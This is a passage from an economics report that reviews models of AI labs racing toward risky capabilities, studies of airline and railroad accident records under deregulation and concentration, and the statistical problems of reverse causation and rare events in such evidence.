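The results in the table assume that the total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each of two labs accounts for half of it and each of four labs for a quarter. Gan also considered the case where each lab adds the same amount of danger regardless of how many others there are. The hurdle is then about 7.5 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four. A fourth lab makes each of the others slightly less eager to race, because each lab's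 expected share of the prize shrinks while the business it would lose in a catastrophe does not. Each lab may therefore spend a smaller share on capability research as the industry grows. Total risk still increased with every lab added, from one to five, because a catastrophe could start in more places.

Publication could end the race without reducing the number of labs. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, research at any lab would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. Each lab would then weigh the whole danger against what it would lose by waiting, and all of them would slow to the pace of the single lab in the table. Real open-source releases fall far short of this because developers publish late and keep some findings private. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

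Voluntary restraint by one lab would lower the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. If one of the three labs slowed to the coordinated pace, the other two would reduce their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. The White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, does not slow the race in this model.

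When one of N labs shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a lab's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. That multiple is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' hope that one firm's caution will spread is therefore most realistic in a duopoly.

### Two firms that can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one speed and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. While the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race or "pace" by staying level with safety knowledge.

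A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the risk from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start with equal capability cannot sustain permanent pacing. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by departing from it alone) and constant racing is not. Between these limits, either behavior can be an equilibrium.

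With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, for example, a firm with a small lead would do better if both firms paced. But if it expects its rival to race regardless, it races too, because racing immediately earns it 0.3448 per unit of initial profit, while slowing down until the rival catches up earns it 0.3396. The same two firms, with the same market concentration, could therefore be safe or reckless depending on what each expects the other to do.

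Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms can sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger. Less danger makes pacing harder, because the risk of disaster gives the firms their reason to hold back, and firms that consider that risk small will race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can develop a model internally without its rival knowing can build a larger lead before the rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the rival finds out quickly. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about other teams could increase the danger, but their teams choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can only respond by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back, which is closer to the position of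 companies that release several models a year. However, their model has only two firms, so it cannot show whether four could sustain the same restraint.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of game money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

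The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had moved further won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. In the 90 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything.

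The researchers had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they did not. A player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and reported that players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

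The evidence for this is weak. It comes mainly from rounds after both players had chosen Safe, where the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that pooled all these situations found no clear effect of position.

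The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In that simpler analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The link was weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, and none of these associations shows causation. Still, people who match a rival's recklessness, and perhaps a rival's caution, behave somewhat like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

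Every race had two players, so the experiment did not test whether more competitors lead to more risk. Only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it, whereas in an AI race much of the harm would fall on other people.

### Competition among firms that use AI

Competition has a different effect in Tsoy's model, which deals with ordinary accidents. One company provides a language model to two or more competing firms. A travel agency, for example, might use it to run a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. Such accidents add to the agency's costs. Both the provider and the agency can reduce these accidents by paying for more safety training, though each batch of data helps less than the last.

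Suppose two such firms sell similar products, with a substitutability of 0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. The first unit of either product is worth at most $1 to a customer, and each unit costs 50 cents to supply, including the cost of accidents. If safety training lowers one firm's cost to 40 cents, Tsoy's formulas imply that its profit before paying for the training rises by 78 percent and its rival's falls by 25 percent. Competing firms ignore the rival's loss, so they generally invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit. A single owner of both firms would count that loss and invest less.

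The company that provides the model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. Its safety work lowers costs for every firm that uses the model, but it receives only part of that benefit because it has to bargain with each firm over the fee. A legal minimum raises safety investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result supports competition among companies that build products on AI models but does not show that competition among frontier developers would prevent a catastrophe.

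### What each model assumes about the number of firms

| Model | Number of firms | What another firm adds |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number | A team with a new, random level of capability |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Varies | No new resources, because the firms share a fixed pool |
| Gan | Two or more, with calculations for up to five | A lab with its own computing power, and in one version its own extra danger |
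| Fudenberg and Koh | Two | Not studied |
| Tsoy | One provider and at least two firms using its model | Another competing product |

These assumptions affect what the models imply about mergers. A merger that pools two developers' resources is closest to the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which fewer firms share the same total. Going from three labs to two in Gan's model is more like a lab closing, because the remaining labs gain no computing power. In Gan's equations, doubling a lab's computing power speeds up its research by about 41 percent if it spends the same share on research, so a merged lab would have to halve that share to keep its old pace. The version of Gan's model in which each lab adds extra danger is a better guide to what happens when a newcomer brings its own computing power.

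Competition can also become more dangerous even if the number of firms stays the same. Choi and colleagues find that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike.

Frazier's main reason for expecting competition to help safety is that customers will choose the safer developer. The models of catastrophe by Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Fudenberg and Koh all leave out such customers. Adding them would give developers a reward for safety to weigh against the reward for speed.

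## Accident records of airlines and railroads

Airlines have millions of customers, who care a great deal about avoiding crashes. Federal agencies have recorded American airline and railroad accidents for decades, and economists have compared these records with changes in the law, companies' profits and, in a few studies, market concentration.

### What happened after airline deregulation

Before 1978, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board kept US airlines from competing on price and made it hard for them to enter or leave a route. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed those controls, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to regulate safety. Critics feared that airlines would respond to price competition by skimping on safety.

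The economist Nancy Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, found no sign that deregulation had raised the overall accident rate, which kept falling along its earlier trend. She cites a calculation by Barnett and Higgins that a passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. She also cites Oster and Zorn, who sorted accidents by their first cause. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent per million departures, compared with 54 percent for all accidents, whereas worse maintenance should have made equipment failure the cause of a larger share of accidents.

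Kennet studied maintenance directly, using the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines ran their engines longer between visits to the repair shop, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. The sample is small, but the airlines may have learned to maintain engines more efficiently, so less frequent shop visits alone don't show that they invested less in safety.

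The airlines that entered the market after 1978 had a worse record. In 1979–86 the risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 870,000 at 19 new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million at the established ones. But the newcomers carried few passengers, and their figure comes from only three fatal accidents. If the difference is real, competition may add danger by bringing in inexperienced firms, even when it doesn't make existing firms careless.

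Deregulation also changed how people traveled. In many small towns, commuter airlines with small aircraft replaced jets. Rose's figures imply 0.87 deaths per million passenger trips on the larger commuter airlines, compared with 0.60 on jets. Driving the same routes was more dangerous than either, at about 2 deaths per million trips, and some people switched from driving to flying because flights became cheaper or more frequent. McKenzie and Warner estimated that this switch saved 1,700 lives a year. Rose thought the shift they assumed was implausibly large, but calculated that even a fifth of it would save more than 300 lives a year, which is more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years. By lowering prices, competition can therefore save lives even if it doesn't make the product itself safer.

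### Profitable airlines and struggling ones

If competition weakens safety, lower profits are one likely reason, because an airline short of money may put off repairs or hire less experienced pilots. Early studies found little evidence of this. Golbe (1986) compared 11 large domestic airlines in two four-year periods in the 1960s and found slightly more accidents at the more profitable ones, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. As Rose points out, accidents are so rare that a sample this small could have missed a real effect.

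Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose tested whether an airline's accident rate depends on its operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking an accident's effect on profit for its cause. Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, its foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

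A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every 4 million flights. This estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the effect was larger and more certain when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average. That makes it less likely that the association arises only because some airlines have managers who are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

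The link was strongest at small airlines. The same increase in margin was associated with about 16 percent fewer accidents at small airlines, 6 percent fewer at medium-sized ones and no change at large ones. There were too few accidents to show that these differences were real, so Rose looked at incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident. In 1981–86, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or that the FAA may watch them more closely.

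Peter Madsen, a professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), found a different pattern among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The period included 915 accidents, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. According to BYU, airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were very close to target. Each 10 percent deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. A check using 5,829 incidents showed the same pattern.

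Madsen's explanation is that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. An airline far below its target cannot reach it by skimping on maintenance, and one far above has no need to. Madsen's pattern implies that a modest recovery would make airlines that are losing money more dangerous, which conflicts with Rose's finding for those airlines. The two studies cover different decades, and Rose used the profit margin itself, while Madsen compared an airline's results with a goal based on its recent past.

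Financial pressure can also affect the whole industry at once. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, counted accidents and serious incidents at US airlines in each month from 1990 to 2014. A 10 percent rise in the price of jet fuel was associated with 8 to 9 percent more accidents and serious incidents three months later. Airlines also broke more workplace safety rules per inspection after fuel prices rose, which suggests that managers had been saving money on safety. But the link between fuel prices and accidents appeared only at a three-month delay, and at shorter delays it was weak or reversed.

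### Profit and concentration are different things

Rose's study compares airlines after removing whatever affected all of them in the same year, so it shows what tends to happen when one airline does better financially than the others. A change in national concentration affects all airlines at once, so the study does not test whether having fewer airlines would raise profits and thereby reduce accidents. Rose wrote that the result "does not argue for or against economic deregulation", because a conclusion about deregulation would also require knowing how it had changed profits.

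Concentration can rise because profits are low. *Airline Competition* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the attacks of September 2001 and the recession of 2007–09 caused heavy losses that led to bankruptcies and mergers. Eight airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013. Several profitable years followed, but anyone who looked only at the merger years would have found rising concentration alongside financial distress.

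Even if concentration raised profits, the effect on safety would probably be modest. Rose's estimate implies that if mergers raised every airline's margin by five percentage points, accidents would fall by about 5 percent. By comparison, the accident rate fell by 54 percent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after it.

### Two studies of airline concentration

Stamolampros also tested concentration itself, using the HHI for domestic flights. When the index rose by 1 percent from one month to the next, airlines had about 2.8 percent fewer accidents and serious incidents. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 6 percent fewer to 0.1 percent more, so the main estimate falls just short of the usual standard of significance, though several alternative versions meet it.

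This estimate is weak evidence about the effects of mergers. The model uses monthly changes in the index, so a merger that permanently raised concentration would affect the result mainly through the month when it first appeared in the traffic figures. The result depends largely on short-term changes in airlines' traffic shares, and there is no obvious reason these would quickly affect how well an airline maintains its planes.

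In *Aviation Economics*, a doctoral dissertation, Sleiman (2021) examined 850 accidents and incidents at US airlines between 1995 and 2018. The dissertation covers how competition was related to the number of people injured in each event, but not to how often events occurred. After controlling for the pilot's age and experience, the aircraft, the flying conditions, the airline and the year, Sleiman found that events in more competitive months injured more people. A 147-point fall in the HHI was associated with about five and a half times as many expected injuries.

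That effect is too large to be credible. A merger between two airlines with 8.6 percent of passengers each would raise the index by about 147 points, so the estimate implies that it would prevent more than 80 percent of the injuries in each accident. When Sleiman measured competition by the share of passengers outside the eight largest airlines, an equally unusual change in that share was associated with only 45 to 47 percent more injuries. A few disasters also strongly influence the result. Of the 850 aircraft, 19 were destroyed, and about 94 percent of the people on board them died, while serious harm was rare on the others. Sleiman suggests that airlines in a concentrated market reinvest their extra profits in safety, but the dissertation has no data on safety spending.

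Both studies suggest that safety is greater in a more concentrated market, but neither covers a market close to a monopoly or duopoly. The national index stayed between about 720 and 1,390, equivalent to between 14 and 7 airlines of equal size. A national index can also misrepresent how much competition passengers see. GAO reports that the United States has fewer major airlines than at any time since 1978, but that inflation-adjusted fares were lower in 2024 than in 2007 and the cheapest airlines had a larger presence. GAO takes the lower fares and this larger presence as signs of stronger competition.

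### Service that passengers can see

The evidence on punctuality is stronger and points the other way. GAO reviewed 40 studies of the airline mergers completed between 2005 and 2016. The studies generally found that, in the short run, flights were late or canceled more often on routes where a merger had removed a competitor. Service improved on routes that a merged airline entered for the first time. Fares followed the same pattern. The three most reliable fare studies found increases of 1 to 8 percent on routes that both merging airlines had served.

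Researchers can study delays this way because delays happen every day and a merger removes a competitor from some routes but not others. They can't easily do the same for safety. Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that an airline moves its planes and crews between routes, so it has to choose one level of safety for its whole network. Losing a rival between two cities might make the airline less punctual there, but it is unlikely to make those flights more dangerous.

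Savage also explains why airlines compete on punctuality and comfort but rarely on safety. Passengers can compare schedules and legroom before they buy, but they cannot observe the chance of a crash. Even experts struggle to estimate it for a single airline, and the records of most mainstream American airlines are statistically indistinguishable. An airline that spent more than its rivals on safety could not easily prove it, and advertising it might only remind passengers of the risk of a crash.

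Passengers do not avoid an airline for long after a crash. In the United States between 1960 and 1985, an airline that had a crash lost business equal to about 10 to 15 percent of one month's demand. In Taiwan, the airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly demand for two and a half months, and demand at rival airlines fell temporarily by 5 percent. When a crash also reduces demand for rivals, it weakens the business-stealing incentive that helps safety in some of the economic models. Savage thinks passengers can probably recognize and avoid a notoriously dangerous airline, so competition may still discipline the worst firms.

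Airlines do not compete much on safety, even though their accident records have been public for decades and their customers' own lives are at stake. This is a problem for Frazier's argument that buyers will choose the safer AI developer.

### Freight railroads

American freight railroads became far more concentrated than airlines. The country had more than 70 large railroads in 1975 and eight in 2015. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 allowed railroads to set their own rates and abandon unprofitable lines. Reported accidents fell from 12,152 in 1976 to 2,407 in 2015, although trains covered roughly the same total distance.

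In *Safety in Numbers?*, Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal tested whether concentration contributed to this fall. They calculated the HHI for each state in each quarter from 1975 to 2016 and compared it with the number of accidents. They then added controls in steps to account for other differences between places and periods. The table converts their estimates to the usual 10,000-point scale.

| Differences removed, each row adding to the one above | Fewer accidents per state and quarter for each 1,000-point rise in the HHI |
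|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Train mileage, number of railroads, unemployment and size of the workforce | 2.7 |
| Lasting differences between states, such as terrain | 2.2 |
| Changes affecting the whole country in a given year | 1.0 |
| Seasons | 1.0 |
| Changes affecting one region in a given year | 0.5 |

In the last row, concentrated markets still had fewer accidents, but the difference was less than a fifth of its original size. Shashoua and colleagues summarize the remaining effect as 0.4 percent fewer accidents for each 1 percent rise in the HHI. That figure applies to conditions in 2016, when accidents were relatively rare. At the averages for the whole period, the same estimate gives a reduction of about 0.14 percent.

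The result also changes when the analysis includes only the largest railroads, which account for about 80 percent of both mileage and accidents. Higher concentration is then associated with more accidents, which Shashoua and colleagues take as a warning against leaving out small companies. But in the same calculation, each additional large railroad in a state is associated with nearly seven more accidents a quarter. So among the large railroads, there were fewer accidents where there were fewer companies, but more where a given number of companies divided the traffic more unequally. The link between the number of companies and accidents may not be an effect of competition, since busier states attract more railroads and also have more accidents.

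The measure of concentration is rough, too. The researchers knew how far each railroad's trains traveled nationally but not in each state, so they divided the distance equally among the states where it operated. A railroad that ran nine-tenths of its trains in Texas and the rest in nine other states would appear equally large in all ten. Dividing the distance in proportion to each state's workforce gave a similar but less certain result.

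Shashoua and colleagues then examined why concentration might prevent accidents. Capital spending, such as on track and equipment, accounted for 67 percent of the effect. This fits the idea that railroads with more money invest in safer operations, as do two earlier studies they cite. Golbe (1983) found that profitable railroads had fewer accidents before deregulation, and Savage (1998) found that worsening finances in the 1960s had led to more accidents.

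Accidents can also fall after a merger because there is less switching, even if the merged company is no more careful and spends no more on safety than before. When a shipment travels over two companies' lines, workers have to switch its cars from one company's train to the other's. Six railroad workers died while switching cars between 2009 and 2013. If the two companies merge, some of these transfers are no longer needed. Less switching accounted for 68 percent of the effect on accidents, and a reduction in the hours employees worked accounted for 78 percent.

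These shares add up to more than 200 percent because the researchers tested each explanation separately, and the three overlap. The tests also leave out the adjustments for year and region, so the effect they divide among the explanations is nearly four times as large as the one in the table's last row. Concentration rose over these decades while working hours and accidents both fell, and that shared trend could make the drop in hours look like a cause of the drop in accidents. The study therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from greater investment in safety.

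Most of the accidents in the study were derailments, and a railroad had to report one only if the damage to track, equipment and structures exceeded a threshold, which was $10,500 in 2014. The damage figures exclude the cost of cleaning up hazardous materials. Railroads have a reason to prevent this kind of damage however many rivals they have, because much of it is to their own property. The researchers found no clear effect of concentration on fatal accidents, but there were so few of these accidents that the researchers could have missed an effect.

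## Why accident statistics can mislead: reverse causation and rare events

The airline and railroad studies have two weaknesses that better record-keeping would not fix. Concentration and safety can rise together even if neither affects the other, and serious accidents are so rare that chance can hide a real effect or make one appear where none exists.

### Why concentration and safety may rise together

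Economists speak of endogeneity when concentration and safety cause each other or share a hidden cause. This can happen when safer firms grow. Suppose two hospitals each treat half of a city's heart attack patients, and 90 percent survive at one and 80 percent at the other. The HHI is 5,000 and the city's survival rate is 85 percent. If patients learn of the difference and the better hospital's share rises to 70 percent, the HHI rises to 5,800 and the survival rate to 87 percent. Survival and concentration have both risen, although neither hospital has changed its care.

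*Health Care Exceptionalism?* (Chandra, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern among American hospitals treating patients on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Hospitals with better survival rates had more patients and grew faster. Between 1996 and 2008, the share of heart attack patients who lived at least 30 days rose by 3.9 percentage points, and about a quarter of that rise came from more patients going to better hospitals. Size may also improve quality, because staff at a busy hospital get more practice. But the link between quality and market share was stronger among patients who transferred from another hospital than among those who arrived through the emergency room, which suggests that choice of hospital explains part of the link.

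Accidents can also raise concentration by driving dangerous suppliers out of a market. The airbag maker Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017, after a recall of 42 million vehicles and 12 deaths linked to its airbags. A study might find high concentration alongside many deaths or few, depending on whether it covered the year of the bankruptcy or a few years later. Neither result would show whether merging two healthy airbag makers would save lives.

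A change in the law can affect both concentration and safety. After the Staggers Act freed American railroads to set their own rates, they earned more per ton-mile of freight. Shashoua and colleagues suggest that this extra money paid for better track and equipment and allowed railroads to merge. If so, accidents would have fallen as the industry consolidated even if the mergers themselves prevented no accidents.

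Stricter regulation could also make an industry both safer and more concentrated. In the late 1970s the FAA tightened its rules on pilot qualifications, crew training and maintenance at commuter airlines. Rose reports that the death rate of their passengers fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Where such rules cost a small airline more per passenger than a large one, they can also push the smallest airlines out of the market.

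Technology may improve while an industry consolidates. Rail stressing, for example, keeps track from cracking or buckling in extreme temperatures, and a railroad can use it regardless of how many rivals it has. If such techniques spread while the number of large railroads was falling, accidents would have fallen over the same period. *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power* (Miller, 2024) reviews studies that follow single industries over long periods and finds that advances in technology explain a great deal of how those industries changed.

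Hidden causes can also make concentration look more dangerous than it is. Mountains make accidents more likely and make it expensive for a second railroad to lay track, so mountainous states may have both less competition and more accidents. If terrain were the main lasting difference between states, adjusting for lasting differences would have increased the apparent benefit of concentration. In the railroad study, the adjustment reduced the apparent benefit, so other differences must have mattered more.

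### The case against concentration regressions

Economists had this argument about profits long before anyone applied it to safety. For decades, many used regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another, to compare industries. They found that profits tended to be higher in concentrated industries, and usually concluded that firms there competed less and overcharged customers.

Harold Demsetz challenged that conclusion in 1973. According to the Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), his idea came from a remark that General Motors, then by far the largest American carmaker, was the only one making money. High prices from weak competition should have made smaller carmakers profitable too, so if only General Motors made money, it had probably grown large because it was better at making cars. Demsetz found that large firms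 had lower costs than their smaller rivals in concentrated industries, but not in unconcentrated ones.

Both explanations can be partly true. In 1977 Sam Peltzman found that concentration was linked to higher prices, but much more strongly to lower costs. *Productivity, Prices, and Concentration in Manufacturing* (Peltzman, 2022) reports a similar pattern in American manufacturing from 1982 to 2012, when high and rising concentration was linked to faster productivity growth.

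Two surveys in the 1989 *Handbook of Industrial Organization* marked economists' shift from comparing industries to studying them one at a time. Schmalensee's *Inter-industry studies of structure and performance* concluded that comparisons across industries can describe useful patterns but rarely identify causes. Timothy Bresnahan's survey covered the newer research, which modeled how firms in a single industry behaved. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton renewed the criticism of concentration regressions in 2019. *On the misuse of regressions of price on the HHI* (Miller, Berry and colleagues, 2022), an article on merger cases, argues that demand, costs and the forces behind them determine both price and the HHI, so a regression of one on the other does not measure a causal effect.

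The same objection applies to regressions of accidents on the HHI. The HHI can rise because two firms merge, which may change how carefully the combined firm works; because a failing firm closes, which may remove the most dangerous firm; or because the best firm wins customers from the others, which may move those customers to a safer firm. A regression gives a single estimate for all three cases, which may not be right for any of them.

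The index still has some use in judging mergers. Miller and colleagues accept that a merger in a concentrated market is more likely to harm competition. Koh (2024) shows that, under two standard models of demand, the harm a merger does to consumers is related to how much it raises the HHI. The harm also depends on the size of the market, how strongly buyers respond to prices and how sales are divided among the firms. But Koh's result concerns changes in the index caused by mergers, and it does not cover safety.

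### Methods that replaced them

One alternative is to find an instrument, something that changes concentration and affects accidents only through that change. Suppose a conglomerate loses money on hotels and has to close a railroad that ran in some states but not others. If, relative to the other states, the HHI in those states rises by 500 points and accidents fall by two a quarter, the estimated effect of a 500-point rise is two fewer accidents a quarter. The estimate is wrong if some of the freight moved to trucks, because fewer trains would have meant fewer accidents anyway. It is also unreliable if the closure barely changed the HHI, since a chance difference of one accident would then look like a huge effect. Fuel prices would be a poor instrument for airline concentration because high prices can bankrupt some airlines but may also lead the survivors to skimp on safety.

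Difference-in-differences estimates a merger's effect by comparing the change in affected markets with the change in similar unaffected markets. *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses* (Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto, 2025) applies this method to fares after three large US airline mergers. On routes that both merging airlines had served nonstop, the average fare fell by $1.92, from $228.25 to $226.33. On comparison routes, it rose by $10.10, from $185.65 to $195.75. The difference between these changes suggests that the mergers lowered fares by about $12.

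That conclusion depends on the assumption that fares on both sets of routes would have followed the same trend without the mergers. For example, airlines might be more likely to merge where demand is already weakening, and fares there would have lagged even without a merger. Aryal and colleagues repeated a fuller version of the comparison from earlier research and estimated the fall in fares at 4 to 7.5 percent. When they allowed for different trends, the effect almost disappeared.

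A structural model describes how customers choose, what each firm's costs are and how firms compete. Researchers fit the model to data from before a merger and then predict the merger's effects. In the airline case, the model predicted that fares would fall by 2.9 to 5.1 percent if the merged airline had the lower of the two partners' costs and airlines competed as hard as before. Changing either assumption changed the prediction. A similar model of safety would also need to specify how spending prevents accidents and how much of the danger buyers can see, and researchers seldom have the data for that.

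Aryal and colleagues also compared routes that had one or two airlines before the mergers. Fares were 2.9 to 6.2 percent higher on routes that went from two airlines to one. So reasonable methods give conflicting results on whether losing a competitor raises or lowers fares, even though researchers have data on a tenth of all tickets sold in the United States. Studies of fatal accidents have far less data.

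### How many accidents a comparison needs

Suppose researchers compare two groups of airlines that make the same number of flights, one in a competitive market and one in a concentrated market. One group averages one fatal accident every 5 million flights and the other averages two. The power of the study is the chance that it will detect this difference, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent.

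If the two groups were equally safe, each accident would be equally likely to happen in either one. Each group's share of D accidents would then average 1/2, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of chance variation) of 0.5/√D. If one group had twice the other's accident rate, its share would average 2/3, with a standard deviation of √(2/3 × 1/3)/√D, or about 0.471/√D.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if the share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 1/2, which limits false alarms to 5 percent. To pass that test 80 percent of the time, the expected share of 2/3 must lie a further 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. So

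(2/3 − 1/2) × √D = 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471 ≈ 1.376,

which gives D = (1.376 × 6)² ≈ 68 accidents. If each group makes N million flights, the safer one can expect N/5 accidents and the other 2N/5, or 3N/5 in all. Setting that equal to 68 gives N ≈ 113 million flights in each group.

IATA (2026), the airlines' international trade association, counted 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025, eight of which ended in fatal accidents. The table compares that traffic with the number of flights needed to detect effects of different sizes.

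| True increase in the fatal accident rate | Accidents needed in total | Flights needed in each group | Years of world flying, at the 2025 level, for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 percent (triple) | 29 | 36 million | 0.9 |
| 100 percent (double) | 68 | 113 million | 2.9 |
| 50 percent | 194 | 388 million | 10 |
| 20 percent | 950 | 2.2 billion | 56 |
| 10 percent | 3,460 | 8.2 billion | 213 |

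A study of one region would take much longer. IATA's figures imply that North American airlines made about 9.5 million flights in 2025. If a wave of mergers doubled the fatal accident rate across all these airlines, detecting the change would take about 12 years of flights before the mergers and 12 years after. Other factors that affect safety would also change over that time. Worldwide, fatal accidents fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–25. That improvement could hide much of the harm from the mergers, and it also makes later studies harder because there are fewer accidents to compare.

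A study with too few accidents will usually miss a real effect, so a finding of "no significant difference" may mean very little. When such a study does find an effect, it tends to exaggerate its size. With only 17 accidents, at least 13 would have to fall in one group to pass the usual test. A true doubling of the accident rate could therefore reach significance only if the data showed more than a tripling.

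### The rule of three

Researchers can put an upper limit on the risk of a disaster that has never happened. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if no event has occurred in n trials, the upper 95 percent limit on its probability is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

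An airline that has made a million flights without a fatal accident has shown only that its risk is probably below 3 in a million. That limit is 15 times the rate of one in 5 million used above, and the airline would need 15 million such flights to bring it down to that rate. Airlines from North Asia had no deaths on board in 2024 or 2025, when they made about 12.5 million flights. The upper limit on their risk is therefore about one in 4.2 million flights, which is worse than the world average of one in 5.6 million. Two years is too short a record to show that they are safer than other airlines.

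The rule holds only if every trial carries the same risk. If developers had released 100 AI models without a catastrophe, the rule would put the upper limit on the risk at about 3 percent per release. But that limit would not apply to a new model that could do things the first 100 could not. A record without disasters also can't show whether competition affects safety. If neither a concentrated market nor a competitive one has had a disaster, one could still be many times more dangerous than the other.

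### Near misses and minor accidents

Because disasters are rare, researchers often count smaller events. The world's airlines had one accident of any kind per 760,000 flights in 2025, so detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 17 million flights in each group instead of 113 million. Stamolampros counted incidents as well as accidents for this reason. Counting smaller events is reasonable if the precautions that prevent small mishaps also prevent large ones.

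But airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report. Suppose one airline has 100 hazardous incidents and reports 90, while a less careful one has 150 and reports 60. The less careful airline appears a third safer. Rose describes research in which new airlines reported fewer near collisions in the air than established ones, and warns that the new airlines may have reported a smaller share of those that occurred. Similarly, if two airlines merged and adopted the stricter partner's reporting system, their recorded incidents would rise even if their flights were no more dangerous.

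Accident counts also depend on definitions. IATA counts an event as an accident if, among other conditions, the damage exceeds $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes events with milder damage, and the official figures understate how much safety has improved. Until 2025 IATA also published the rate at which accidents destroyed aircraft or left them beyond repair. Some owners had scrapped damaged planes only because repairs would have cost too much, so IATA dropped that measure.

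Even accurate counts of small accidents may be a poor guide to large ones, because the two often have different causes. The most common accidents in 2025 included planes scraping their tails on the runway and vehicles hitting planes on the ground. None involved loss of control in flight, which is a leading cause of deaths. The overall accident rate fell from 1.42 per million flights in 2024 to 1.32 in 2025, but deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Two crashes caused 77 percent of the deaths in 2025.

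The choice of measure also affected what researchers concluded about the airlines that entered the American market after deregulation. In a study by Evans that Rose describes, the newcomers had fewer than half as many accidents as established airlines, other things being equal. Oster and Zorn, using a broad definition of newcomers, found that they had about four times as many fatal accidents per departure. Most newcomers had no deaths, so a few airlines account for the difference. One of them, World Airlines, had only two accidents in 1981–85, but it made so few flights that its fatal accident rate was 51 per million departures. It had also flown charters before deregulation, and if it were excluded for that reason, the newcomers would look considerably safer.

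## Natural experiments in hospitals, inspection stations and nuclear plants

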